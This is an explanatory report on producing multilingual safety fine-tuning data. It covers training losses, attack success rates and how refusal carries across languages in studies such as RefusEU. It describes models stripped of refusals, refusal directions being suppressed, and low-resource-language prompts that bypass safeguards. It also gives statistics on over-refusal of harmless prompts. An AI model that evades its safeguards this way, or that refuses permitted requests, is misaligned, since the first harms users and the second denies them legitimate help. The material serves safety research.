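# The costs and safety gains of producing multilingual safety fine-tuning data

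## What multilingual safety fine-tuning data is and how its effect is measured

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Safety fine-tuning data are the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and follow stated norms, such as those for replying to someone who mentions self-harm. Multilingual safety fine-tuning data include such examples in more than one language.

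Developers need such data because safety training covers languages other than English much more thinly than pretraining does, as Mustafa and Wu observe in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (2026). Pretraining text comes in many languages, so a model can often hold a conversation in Bengali or Swahili. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag report in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) that a model may give a harmful answer to a prompt it reliably refuses in English once someone translates the prompt and adapts it to local circumstances.

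### What a training example contains

The simplest training example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. The data should include harmful prompts with refusals, but also harmless prompts that look like harmful ones, so that the model learns when not to refuse. Requests about phone messages, in English and Spanish, can illustrate the main kinds of example.

| Kind of example | English prompt | Spanish prompt | Answer in the training data |
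|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt with a refusal | How can I read my partner's messages without her noticing? | ¿Cómo puedo leer los mensajes de mi pareja sin que se entere? | A short refusal in the language of the prompt |
| Harmless lookalike with a helpful answer | How can I read my old messages on my new phone? | ¿Cómo puedo leer mis mensajes antiguos en mi teléfono nuevo? | Full instructions |
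| Preference pair | How can I read my partner's messages without her noticing? | ¿Cómo puedo leer los mensajes de mi pareja sin que se entere? | Two answers: the refusal, marked as preferred, and instructions for spying, marked as dispreferred |
| Norm-following example with careful help | I think my partner is reading my messages. How does spyware get onto a phone? | Creo que mi pareja lee mis mensajes. ¿Cómo llega un programa espía a un teléfono? | Signs to look for and ways to secure the phone, without steps for installing spyware |

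The idea of the lookalike draws heavily on *XSTest*, an English test suite. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and made 200 unsafe contrasts by changing as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, becomes "kill a person". The researchers concluded that models refuse the safe prompts because they react to single words.

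Neuwinger and colleagues produce such pairs automatically and use them for both training and testing. They replace the words that make a prompt harmful with labelled slots, translate the remaining template, and fill the slots once with harmful terms and once with harmless ones. They also separate harmless prompts that a model can safely answer in full (DIRECT) from those where a useful answer must still hold back some details (BOUNDED). The spyware question in the table would be BOUNDED. Their training material contains about 20,500 BOUNDED prompts and 186,600 DIRECT ones, and they note that answers to BOUNDED prompts need tighter control. These answers have to fit the specific question, so they can't be nearly identical across prompts as refusals can.

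### How developers train on the examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. For a prompt *x* with a good answer *y*₊, training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss −log π(*y*₊|*x*), where π(*y*₊|*x*) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The loss approaches zero as the probability approaches one. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) used this loss for safety training in six languages, keeping only the preferred answer from each preference pair. SFT needs just one good answer per prompt, but because unsafe answers never enter the loss, the model gets no direct signal to avoid them.

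Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses both answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a replacement for a longer procedure, in which developers first train a separate reward model on people's preferences and then tune the language model against it by reinforcement learning. DPO works on the pairs directly. It compares the model in training with a frozen reference model, usually the same model as it stood after SFT, and asks of each answer how much more or less probable it has become. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the dispreferred one:

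$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref the reference model, *y*₊ the preferred answer and *y*₋ the dispreferred one. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the procedure holds the model near the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the first logarithm to 2 and lowers the second to −3, the bracket equals 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss drops to about 0.47. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have the largest influence on each update.

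DPO requires a second answer to every prompt and a judgement of which answer is better. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, assembled more than 4,000 such triples of question, preferred answer and dispreferred answer in each of 12 European languages. Every question in their dataset, RefusEU, is harmful and every preferred answer is a refusal, so a model cannot learn when to help from the triples alone. Aakanksha and colleagues dealt with that risk by mixing safety examples with general-purpose preference pairs. Safety examples made up about 15% of the training data in their main experiment.

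### Measuring the effect

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers unsafely. Safety gain is the number of percentage points by which ASR falls in a given language after training. Over-refusal is the share of safe prompts that the model refuses, and language consistency is the share of answers in the language of the prompt. These last two measures are needed to interpret the first two, because a model can have a low ASR and still refuse many safe prompts or answer in the wrong language.

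Suppose a Spanish test contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Before training, a model answers 30 of the harmful prompts unsafely and refuses 4 of the harmless ones, so its ASR is 30% and its over-refusal is 4%. One developer fine-tunes it on refusals and harmless lookalikes, after which it answers 6 harmful prompts unsafely and refuses 7 harmless ones. The safety gain is 24 points, and over-refusal rises by 3 points. A second developer trains the original model on refusals alone until it refuses everything. *XSTest* describes such a model as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". Its ASR is 0%, so its safety gain is 30 points, larger than the first developer's, but its over-refusal is 100%.

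Milder versions of this occur in practice. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on translated prompts in 60 languages, it answered 0.4% of the harmful prompts unsafely but refused 31.8% of the matched harmless ones. On a second set of prompts, in 44 languages, it refused 45.1% of the harmless ones. *PowerBench* (2026) reports that on two English test suites, XSTest and OR-Bench, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones. One exception is Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, which also answered 0.4% of the harmful prompts unsafely on the 60-language test but refused 3.5% of the harmless ones. On the 44-language set, it refused 17% of the harmless prompts.

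Over-refusal is hard to measure, partly because people disagree about which prompts are harmless. Native or fluent speakers checked a sample of Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts and agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. Some of the refusals in the GPT-OSS figures may therefore have been reasonable. The measured rate also depends on whether partial refusals count. In the XSTest experiments of 2023, Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 21.6% in part, so its over-refusal rate was either 38% or nearly 60%.

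A model can also appear safe in a language because it handles that language poorly. If it replies to a harmful Swahili prompt with garbled text, the attack counts as a failure because the reply conveys nothing dangerous. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that safety tests in languages a model barely handles often fail to distinguish poor language ability from safety. A language consistency check catches a related fault, replying in English to a Swahili prompt, but developers need a separate fluency check to catch bad Swahili. Krasnodębska and colleagues ran both checks on RefusEU models, using a language model to score the fluency and correctness of short answers from 1 to 5.

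ASR figures from different studies are seldom comparable because the studies use different prompts and judges. Most studies now use a model judge, a language model that labels answers as safe, harmful or refused. For RefusEU, two safety classifiers labelled each answer and GPT-4o-mini decided where they disagreed, while Neuwinger and colleagues used a single judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B. Studies also report improvement in different units. Aakanksha and colleagues report a 54.7% relative decrease in harmful answers for their DPO model. A decrease of that size would lower ASR by about 22 percentage points for a model that started at 40%, but by only about 2 points for one that started at 4%.

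### Low-resource languages and local harms

A low-resource language has little digital text, and therefore little pretraining data, but it may have many speakers. Mustafa and Wu point out that researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, although it has about 230 million native speakers. They distinguish a lack of data from a lack of tests in the language and from a lack of institutions and annotators. The distinction matters for cost because a developer can more easily buy translation for a language with few tests than find trained annotators where no research community exists.

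Studies define "low-resource language" differently. Joshi and colleagues (2020) sort languages into six classes, from class 0, with virtually no usable digital data, to class 5, with extensive data and strong industrial support. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) applied this scale to the datasets from 43 papers and found that 89.7% include at least one class 5 language and 7.7% include at least one from class 0. Many experiments use looser groupings. RefusEU counts Polish and Czech as low-resource, while *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) objects to such a label for Polish and Thai and accepts only Yoruba as truly low-resource among the 14 languages of an earlier study. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticizes earlier surveys for putting African languages in a generic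 low-resource category. A safety gain "in low-resource languages" may therefore mean a gain in Czech, which is weak evidence about Yoruba.

Harms vary with place as well as language. Aakanksha and colleagues define a global harm as one that people across the world recognise as harmful, and a local harm as one that requires knowledge of a particular culture or history to understand. One of their global examples is a Spanish question about a method of suicide. A local example is a question in Filipino asking why the Badjao should not be educated. This is harmful because the Badjao are an indigenous group that the Philippine education system has left out.

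Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 such prompts and labelled 34% of them as local. The local share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The annotators' choices may explain part of this range, since each group wrote its own prompts, but a developer cannot assume that one proportion of local material will suit every language.

### Why the data are mostly English, and where developers get the rest

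Most open safety datasets are in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 datasets released before 17 December 2024 and found that 113 (78.5%) were in English only. Ten were only in Chinese, five were each in a single other language (Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean or French), and the remaining 16 combined English with other languages. The dataset covering the most languages, 106, was machine-translated from English. Training data was even rarer than these figures suggest, because 112 of the 144 datasets were only for evaluating models, and just six contained examples of good exchanges made specifically for training.

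The 2026 reviews by Mustafa and Wu and by Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues focus on work beyond English, so they do not update the 78.5% figure. The supply of multilingual safety data has grown since that count. The training part of the corpus by Neuwinger and colleagues, released in October 2026, covers 44 languages.

Research attention has followed the same pattern. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, and found a large gap between English and other languages that widened over the period.

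Developers who want a model to behave safely in languages other than English can get training data in four ways. They can use only English data and rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language changes behaviour in another. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani found this insufficient for the European languages they studied. Developers can also translate English examples, by machine or with human translators, have a multilingual model generate prompts and answers, or pay native speakers to write and label examples.

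Most projects combine several of these methods. Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, eight were written entirely by native speakers, two were entirely translated from English, two were entirely synthetic, and 25 mixed methods. These are mostly test sets, but training sets are mixed in the same way. Aakanksha and colleagues used 100 prompts per language from their native speakers as seeds, which Command R+, a multilingual model, rephrased to make more prompts. Two models then wrote answers, and GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair. For general-purpose material, they machine-translated English examples. They measured the fall in harmful answers for the whole mixture, so attributing it to any one source would require a comparison that holds the rest of the mixture fixed.

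## Training on English safety data and relying on transfer

The cheapest way to make a model refuse harmful requests in many languages is to train it on English data and rely on cross-lingual transfer. Each further language adds only the cost of testing, because the developer doesn't have to translate, write or label anything in it. In one experiment with two models and 12 European languages, training on English data alone removed most of the unsafe answers in every language, but the larger model still gave far more of them in Slovenian and Slovak than in English.

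### Why refusal can carry over

In a multilingual model, sentences with the same meaning in different languages tend to produce similar internal activity. Models trained mostly on English text often seem to form English-like representations before producing an answer. If a harmful request in Spanish produces nearly the same activity as its English equivalent, English training that links this activity to a refusal should change the Spanish answer too.

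Researchers can look for this link inside a model. At each step of processing, the model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that harmful and harmless English prompts differ along one direction in this space, and that refusal depends on that direction.

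Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether other languages share this refusal direction. They machine-translated English prompts into 13 languages, including German, Polish, Korean and Yoruba, and tested models on 572 harmful prompts in each. When they suppressed the direction found with English prompts, the models complied with far more harmful requests in the other languages as well. Suppressing directions found with German, Chinese or Thai prompts had nearly the same effect. When they strengthened the English direction instead, the models complied with fewer harmful requests, and Google's Gemma 2 9B complied with none in most languages. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel.

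*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes a similar overlap in the routes that safety-related signals take through a model's layers. It reports that safety behaviour in each language depends on a sparse set of these routes, and that high-resource languages share a small but influential part of that set with other languages. Some training methods now target the shared part directly.

These findings make transfer plausible, but they don't measure how much English training data improves safety in other languages. Wang and colleagues examined finished models and did not control which languages the safety training covered. A shared refusal direction could result from English examples whose effect spread to other languages, or from refusal examples that the developer collected in several languages.

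### Why it can fail

In their title, Wang and colleagues limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model already refuses reliably. Yoruba was the exception among their 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English and 82.9% of the same prompts in Yoruba. Strengthening the English refusal direction in Gemma lowered compliance from 58% to 28% in Yoruba and to zero in most other languages.

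A model can share a refusal mechanism across languages and still fail to trigger it, because the mechanism depends on the model telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompt form distinct clusters in English but lie closer together in other languages. The harmful prompts that the models answered fell between the clusters. The researchers measured separation with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when clusters are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. The score is an imperfect guide to refusal, since Yoruba scored higher than German in the same model, at 0.32, even though the model complied with only 3.5% of the harmful German prompts.

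Poor comprehension can cause the same failure. A model that saw little Tajik in pretraining may not distinguish a question about poisoning someone from a question about treating poisoning, and English safety training is then unlikely to help much. Attack success rates do not distinguish between these causes. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) object that a single success rate combines several causes of failure.

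An October 2026 study, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments on one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, with English and Yoruba for comparison. The table gives each language's resource class on the scale by Joshi and colleagues, where 5 is the best-resourced.

| Language | Resource class | Harmful prompts not refused | Silhouette score | Not refused after strengthening the English direction |
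|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |

The Belarusian refusal direction is close to the English one and affects refusals in other languages about as strongly, except in Bashkir. Directions found with Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. The study concludes that refusal directions are universal only to a degree, which depends on how well the model already refuses in the source language. It also found traces of a refusal signal for Bashkir and Tajik at different depths in the network from the English one, so the model may represent harm in these languages without connecting it to refusal in the usual place.

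The result rests on prompts machine-translated into Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir. The researcher isn't a native speaker of these languages and checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. The measure also overstates harm, because it counts every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of the harmful prompts but gave harmful answers to only 16%. The gap could be wider in Tajik and Bashkir if the model often gives irrelevant answers in those languages.

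Results for African languages are similar. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, then wrote a second version of each with local references and phrasing. The researchers measured how far these prompts moved a model's internal state along the English refusal direction, as a percentage of the movement caused by harmful English prompts. A value of 100% would mean the full English signal carried over, and a negative value would mean the state moved in the opposite direction.

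The results cover four languages in each of three models, or twelve combinations. With literal translations, eleven of the twelve retained less than 10% of the English signal, and six of those were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which retained 27%, although Swahili was negative in the other two models. The effect of local phrasing varied. In Qwen2.5, it weakened the signal for Hausa and slightly strengthened it for Amharic.

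Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models represent the harmful concepts but don't route them to the refusal mechanism. Their evidence is that literal and localized prompts in the same language produce almost identical shifts in the models' internal states, with similarities between 0.95 and 0.996. This shows that the models treat both versions alike, but they could still be misinterpreting both. The study also didn't measure the models' answers, and its main figures come from a single layer. If the refusal signal for some languages sits at another depth, as the October study found for Bashkir, a measurement at one layer will miss part of it.

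### Early training experiments

To find out how much a given set of English examples improves safety, developers need to train a model on English data and test it in other languages, because studies of internal states cannot measure this. Two such experiments from 2024 appeared to support opposite conclusions.

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained models with SFT and reinforcement learning on a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Training in high-resource languages improved the models' behaviour, but training in lower-resource languages helped little. The researchers inferred that the obstacle lay in pretraining. The models also gave more irrelevant answers to harmful prompts in lower-resource languages, as one would expect if comprehension were part of the problem.

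Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO with only English pairs to train models not to continue a text with insults or other toxic language. In mGPT, a small multilingual model, the probability of a toxic continuation across 17 languages fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. They traced this drop to parts of the network that, in many languages, both respond to toxic content and promote toxic words.

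The two results may differ because the studies tested different tasks and trained on different languages. A model can become less toxic by using milder words regardless of the prompt, but to refuse a harmful request and answer a similar harmless one, it has to identify what the user wants. Shen and colleagues' discouraging result concerns training in lower-resource languages, while Li, Yong and Bach tested transfer from English. Their explanations are also compatible. Li, Yong and Bach found that they could predict how much a language would benefit by measuring how closely the model matched its sentences with their English translations, an ability that comes mainly from pretraining.

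### RefusEU

Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU to compare English-only with multilingual refusal training under otherwise similar conditions. It covers English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

The researchers started from 14 categories of harm and 10 styles of attack, such as slang, role play or an appeal to authority. They translated the descriptions and instructions from Polish into the other languages with the machine translation service DeepL, then had language models write the harmful questions directly in each language. In a trial of 500 prompts per language, 97% of the Polish prompts written by Mistral-Small-24B were harmful, compared with 39% of those written by Llama 3.1 70B.

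They then generated more than 100,000 questions per language. A question passed only if two safety classifiers both labelled it unsafe and a language detector confirmed the language. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the refusals, and a version of it modified not to refuse wrote the unsafe answers. The classifiers also checked these. This left each language with 2,889 pairs for training and 1,400 questions for testing, about 4% of the original questions.

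A researcher then reviewed English translations of 100 examples per language. All 1,200 preferred answers were valid refusals, but some dispreferred answers were not dangerous. They were dangerous in 96 of the 100 Polish examples, but in only 63 of the French, 63 of the Latvian and 57 of the German, so many German pairs contrast a refusal with a harmless answer. The training set is also uneven across categories. For each language, it has 350 pairs in each of five categories, including violent crime, but only 48 on hate and 35 on suicide and self-harm. The test has 100 questions in every category.

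The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that other people had modified to stop refusing requests. These models gave unsafe answers to well over half of the harmful test prompts. The researchers trained each model with DPO on four data mixes. The table gives the average ASR over all 12 languages and over the six they class as low-resource, from Polish to Latvian.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, all languages | 8B, low-resource | 70B, all languages | 70B, low-resource |
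|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, refusals removed | 0 | 59.38% | 58.99% | 67.93% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52% | 3.29% | 5.12% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20% | 3.85% | 2.89% | 5.18% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13% | 2.89% | 2.01% | 2.86% |
| All 12 languages, balanced | 34,668 | 3.52% | 5.98% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| Meta's released model, for comparison | – | 10.25% | 18.49% | 3.01% | 4.42% |

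English data alone produced most of the safety gain. It lowered the 70B model's average ASR by 62.8 points, compared with 67.5 points for the balanced mix. Nearly all of the difference comes from the low-resource languages. After English-only training, the 70B model gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of the harmful Slovenian prompts and 13.5% of the Slovak ones, versus 1.5% and 0.7% after training on the balanced mix. In the six low-resource languages, the English-only 70B model was also less safe than Meta's released version.

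For the 8B model, by contrast, the balanced mix had the highest average ASR of the four, the mix without English had the lowest, and the English-only mix had the second lowest. On RTP-LX, a separate multilingual toxicity test, English-only training gave the 8B model its lowest average ASR, at 0.99% compared with 2.23% for balanced data. Krasnodębska and colleagues nevertheless write that balanced data gave the lowest rates in both models, and NASK, the Polish research institute where two of the three researchers work, repeats this on the project's web page. The paper's figures support that claim only for the 70B model, so its conclusion that English-only training is insufficient also rests largely on that model.

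The comparison also mixes the choice of languages with the amount of data. The balanced mix contains twelve times as many pairs as the English-only mix, and because every run went through its data three times, it also involved about twelve times as much training. A fair test would compare 34,668 English pairs with 34,668 balanced ones, or cut the balanced mix to about 240 pairs per language. Without such a run, nobody can tell how much of the 70B model's improvement came from seeing Slovenian and how much from seeing more refusals. Similarly, the six-language mix lowered ASR in the low-resource group from 9.06% to 5.18% even though it included none of that group's six languages. That drop could reflect either transfer from more languages or six times as much data.

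The balanced mix and the mix without English are close in size. Adding English pairs lowered average ASR in the 70B model from 2.01% to 0.47% but raised it in the 8B model from 2.13% to 3.52%. Much of the drop in the 70B model came from Polish, where ASR fell from 8.25% to 0.55%. The researchers don't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so differences of one or two points between mixes may not recur.

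The starting models limit the conclusions further. Llama 3.1 had learned to refuse before other people removed the behaviour, and traces of the original multilingual training may have survived. A few thousand English pairs might restore a suppressed behaviour across languages more easily than they could teach it to a model that had never refused. The test was also favourable, because its questions came from the same process and covered the same harms as the training data. It did not measure over-refusal.

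#### Answers in the wrong language

The 8B model had a low ASR after English-only training, but it answered in the language of the prompt less often. The share of answers in the prompt's language fell from 91.4% to 68.8% overall, from 84.4% to 47.3% in the low-resource group, and from 73.8% to 23.4% in Slovak. An English refusal to a Slovak prompt blocks the harm and counts as safe in the ASR, but it's of little use to someone who doesn't read English, particularly if the prompt was about self-harm.

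With balanced data, average consistency fell just as far, to 68.4%, but the losses were in different languages. The low-resource group kept 70.3%, while French dropped from 97.9% to 22.3%. The mix of six high-resource languages did best, at 81.8%. The 70B model gave nearly all its answers in the right language under every mix. The main exception was Italian after balanced training, at 86.1%. However, the two starting models differed in more than size, since only the 70B version answered consistently before this training.

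General knowledge hardly changed. On Global MMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions, the 8B model scored 52.35 before training, 52.36 after English-only training and 52.04 after balanced training. In low-resource languages, English-only training lowered the 8B model's correctness scores for short answers more than balanced training did. Those scores deserve little weight because, for the mix without English, the published fluency scores in the six high-resource languages match the correctness scores to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

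#### Which language to train on

The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. Every run used the same number of pairs, which avoids the problem of unequal size. The third column below gives the average of their published figures over the eleven languages other than the training language. The last column gives the English-trained model's result on the language in that row.

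| Training language | ASR in that language | Average ASR in the other eleven | ASR in that language after English-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| French | 1.1% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 11.6% | 2.1% |
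| Slovak | 5.0% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 12.1% | 0.4% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% | 3.4% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% | 6.2% |

Training on English pairs transferred best to other languages, and training on Latvian pairs transferred worst. In seven of the eleven other languages, including Latvian and Lithuanian, the model refused more reliably after training on English pairs than after training on the same number of pairs in the language itself. A developer with a small budget and a model of this size might therefore gain little from replacing English pairs with Latvian ones, if only refusals matter.

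Latvian pairs still lowered ASR substantially, from 74.7% to 35% in English and from 53.9% to 8.1% in Latvian. The quality of the pairs is unlikely to explain why Latvian is a poor source, because the French dispreferred answers were no more dangerous than the Latvian ones in the audit, yet French was the best source after English. The model's weaker command of Latvian is a more plausible reason, and it would fit Shen and colleagues' emphasis on pretraining.

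Krasnodębska and colleagues also conclude that safety transfers better between related languages. Some of their results support this. Training on Portuguese left an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.1% in Spanish, compared with an average of 12.1% in other languages, and Czech and Polish also helped each other. But training on Latvian left an ASR of 18.0% in Lithuanian, its closest relative in the set, while training on English left only 3.4% in Lithuanian. Training on French left 1.4% in Slovenian but 13.4% in Italian, which is more closely related to French. Relatedness may help, but in this experiment it mattered less than how well the training language transferred overall.

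Training a model on a language didn't guarantee that it would answer in that language either. The model trained on Slovenian answered 74.6% of Slovenian prompts in Slovenian, compared with 43.7% after English-only training. But the model trained on German answered only 17% of German prompts in German. The researchers note this exception but don't explain it.

### English and Italian

RefusEU measured how well training restores refusals to models that had lost them. Most developers start from a model that already refuses many harmful requests, and the gains from English data can then be less dependable. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, compared English-only with bilingual SFT on small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Most of the models behaved less safely in Italian than in English. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety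 in Italian, and it made some models worse. Adding Italian data did not reliably solve the problem, and bilingual SFT repeatedly did worse than the other mitigations. Changing the instructions in the prompt, which requires no training data, was generally effective.

In RefusEU, by contrast, English-only training cut ASR in Italian from more than 64% to below 4% in both models. The starting models are a more likely reason for the difference than language resources, which can hardly explain it. If a model already refuses most harmful prompts, training has less room to lower its ASR and more room to raise it. The training methods also differ, with SFT used here and DPO in RefusEU.

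Some of the damage may come from fine-tuning itself and not from the safety examples. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined small models from the same three families after training on harmless examples in nine languages, and found that the effect on safety varied by language. A fall in safety after English-only SFT therefore doesn't prove that English refusals fail to transfer, because training on harmless data might also have made the same model less safe. A developer can separate the two effects by training a second copy of the model on the same amount of harmless English data and testing both copies in each target language.

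## Translating English safety data

In RefusEU, a 70B model trained only on English refusals still gave unsafe answers to a fifth of the harmful Slovenian prompts. A developer who already has good English examples can try to close such gaps by translating those examples. The model is then trained on refusals in each target language, and nobody has to write new prompts. Machines can do the translation, and people are needed mainly to find examples whose meaning or harmfulness changed in the process. How many they find depends on the language and on what the developer counts as an error.

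### From an English example to training data

The developer starts by choosing English examples that will still make sense elsewhere. A request for a fake Social Security card makes little sense in India. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort an English safety dataset this way, and the model marked about a quarter of the examples as specific to a region or culture. The developer can drop such examples, adapt them or translate them as they are.

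Harmless prompts that look harmful need particular care in translation because many depend on an English word with two meanings. In English, "kill" applies to both people and computer processes, but the usual German verb for stopping a process is *beenden*, "to end". A correct German translation of "How do I kill a Python process?" therefore contains no alarming word. Its label is still right, but it no longer teaches the model that a prompt containing such a word can be harmless.

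A preference pair contains three texts (a prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred answer), so translating 1,000 pairs into ten languages produces 30,000 texts. Helpful answers and unsafe dispreferred answers are longer and harder to translate than refusals, which are short and much alike. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that good answers in each target language are expensive to produce and prone to translation errors. They propose a training method that needs only translated prompts.

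The developer then checks whether each translation keeps the original meaning and whether the original label still fits. The developer can have a person correct faulty examples or discard them. Discarding them is cheaper, but it removes the most data from the languages that the translation system handles worst, which are often the ones that need the data most.

Training works the same way as with English data, but the developer should test every language afterwards, because translated data can weaken safety even when its content is harmless. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports that, in some settings, fine-tuning small models on harmless translated examples made them comply with adversarial prompts four times as often. This change did not correlate with scores on tests of general ability.

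Developers can divide the translation work between machines and people in several ways:

| Method | How it works | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Raw machine translation | A dedicated system such as Google Translate converts each text | None per text |
| Translation by a language model | A general-purpose model translates, following instructions about tone, slang or harm | None per text, but someone has to write and test the instructions |
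| Post-editing | A person compares each machine translation with the original and corrects it | Reading every text and rewriting some |
| Full professional translation | A translator works from the original, and a second person may revise the result | Writing every text |
| Transcreation | A translator also adapts names, institutions and situations to the target culture | Writing or rewriting every text, researching local customs and checking that the harm is unchanged |

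Real projects mix these methods. A language model can attempt a transcreation, for example, and leave a person to post-edit it.

### What goes wrong

Some translation errors make the label wrong, while others only make the text sound foreign. The lock-picking example below comes from CultureGuard, and the Spanish ones are illustrations.

| Error | Example | Effect on the training example |
|---|---|---|
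| A harmful prompt becomes harmless | "How do I pick a lock?" becomes a Hindi question about opening a lock | Wrong label: the model learns to refuse an ordinary question |
| Slang disappears | "Where can I buy weed?" becomes "¿Dónde puedo comprar maleza?", which is about garden weeds | Wrong label |
| The prompt becomes unintelligible | "How do I hotwire a car?" becomes a Spanish question about making "a hot cable" for a car | No meaningful label: the model learns to refuse nonsense |
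| A harmless prompt becomes harmful | "How do I shoot a wedding?" becomes a question about firing at a wedding | Wrong label: the model learns to answer a threatening question |
| The translating model refuses | The output is an apology instead of a translation | Unusable: if nobody notices, the apology enters the data as a prompt |
| Names and laws stay foreign | A Hindi prompt asks about a US Social Security card | Usually only unnatural |
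| A refusal reads stiffly | "I can't assist with that" becomes "No puedo asistir con eso" instead of "No puedo ayudarte con eso" | Only unnatural |

Unnatural text probably does more damage in answers than in prompts, because a model trained on stiff refusals will give users stiff refusals. Foreign details can make an answer useless even if its label is correct. For example, a reply to someone in Spain who mentions suicide should not give 988, the US crisis line. Stiff prompts may matter less, since Oppong and colleagues found that literal and localized versions of a prompt had almost the same effect on a model's internal state.

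A less visible problem is that the translating model may refuse some prompts. It is likely to refuse the most harmful ones most often, so the translated set may end up milder than the English one. Joshi and colleagues chose Google Translate for CultureGuard partly because it doesn't refuse. Neuwinger and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the harmful words and translating the template that remains.

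### Checking by people

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, built XSafety by post-editing machine translations. This test set has the same 2,800 queries in each of ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. Most of the queries came from a Chinese dataset and the rest from an English one. The researchers removed queries specific to China, ran the remaining text through Google Translate, and paid a data annotation company 3,000 US dollars for two rounds of proofreading by professional translators. The translators also adjusted sentences whose way of expressing the harm did not fit the target culture. They changed 15.5% of the data in the first round and 3.4% in the second. The researchers then inspected a random 10% of the data, and more than 99% of it passed.

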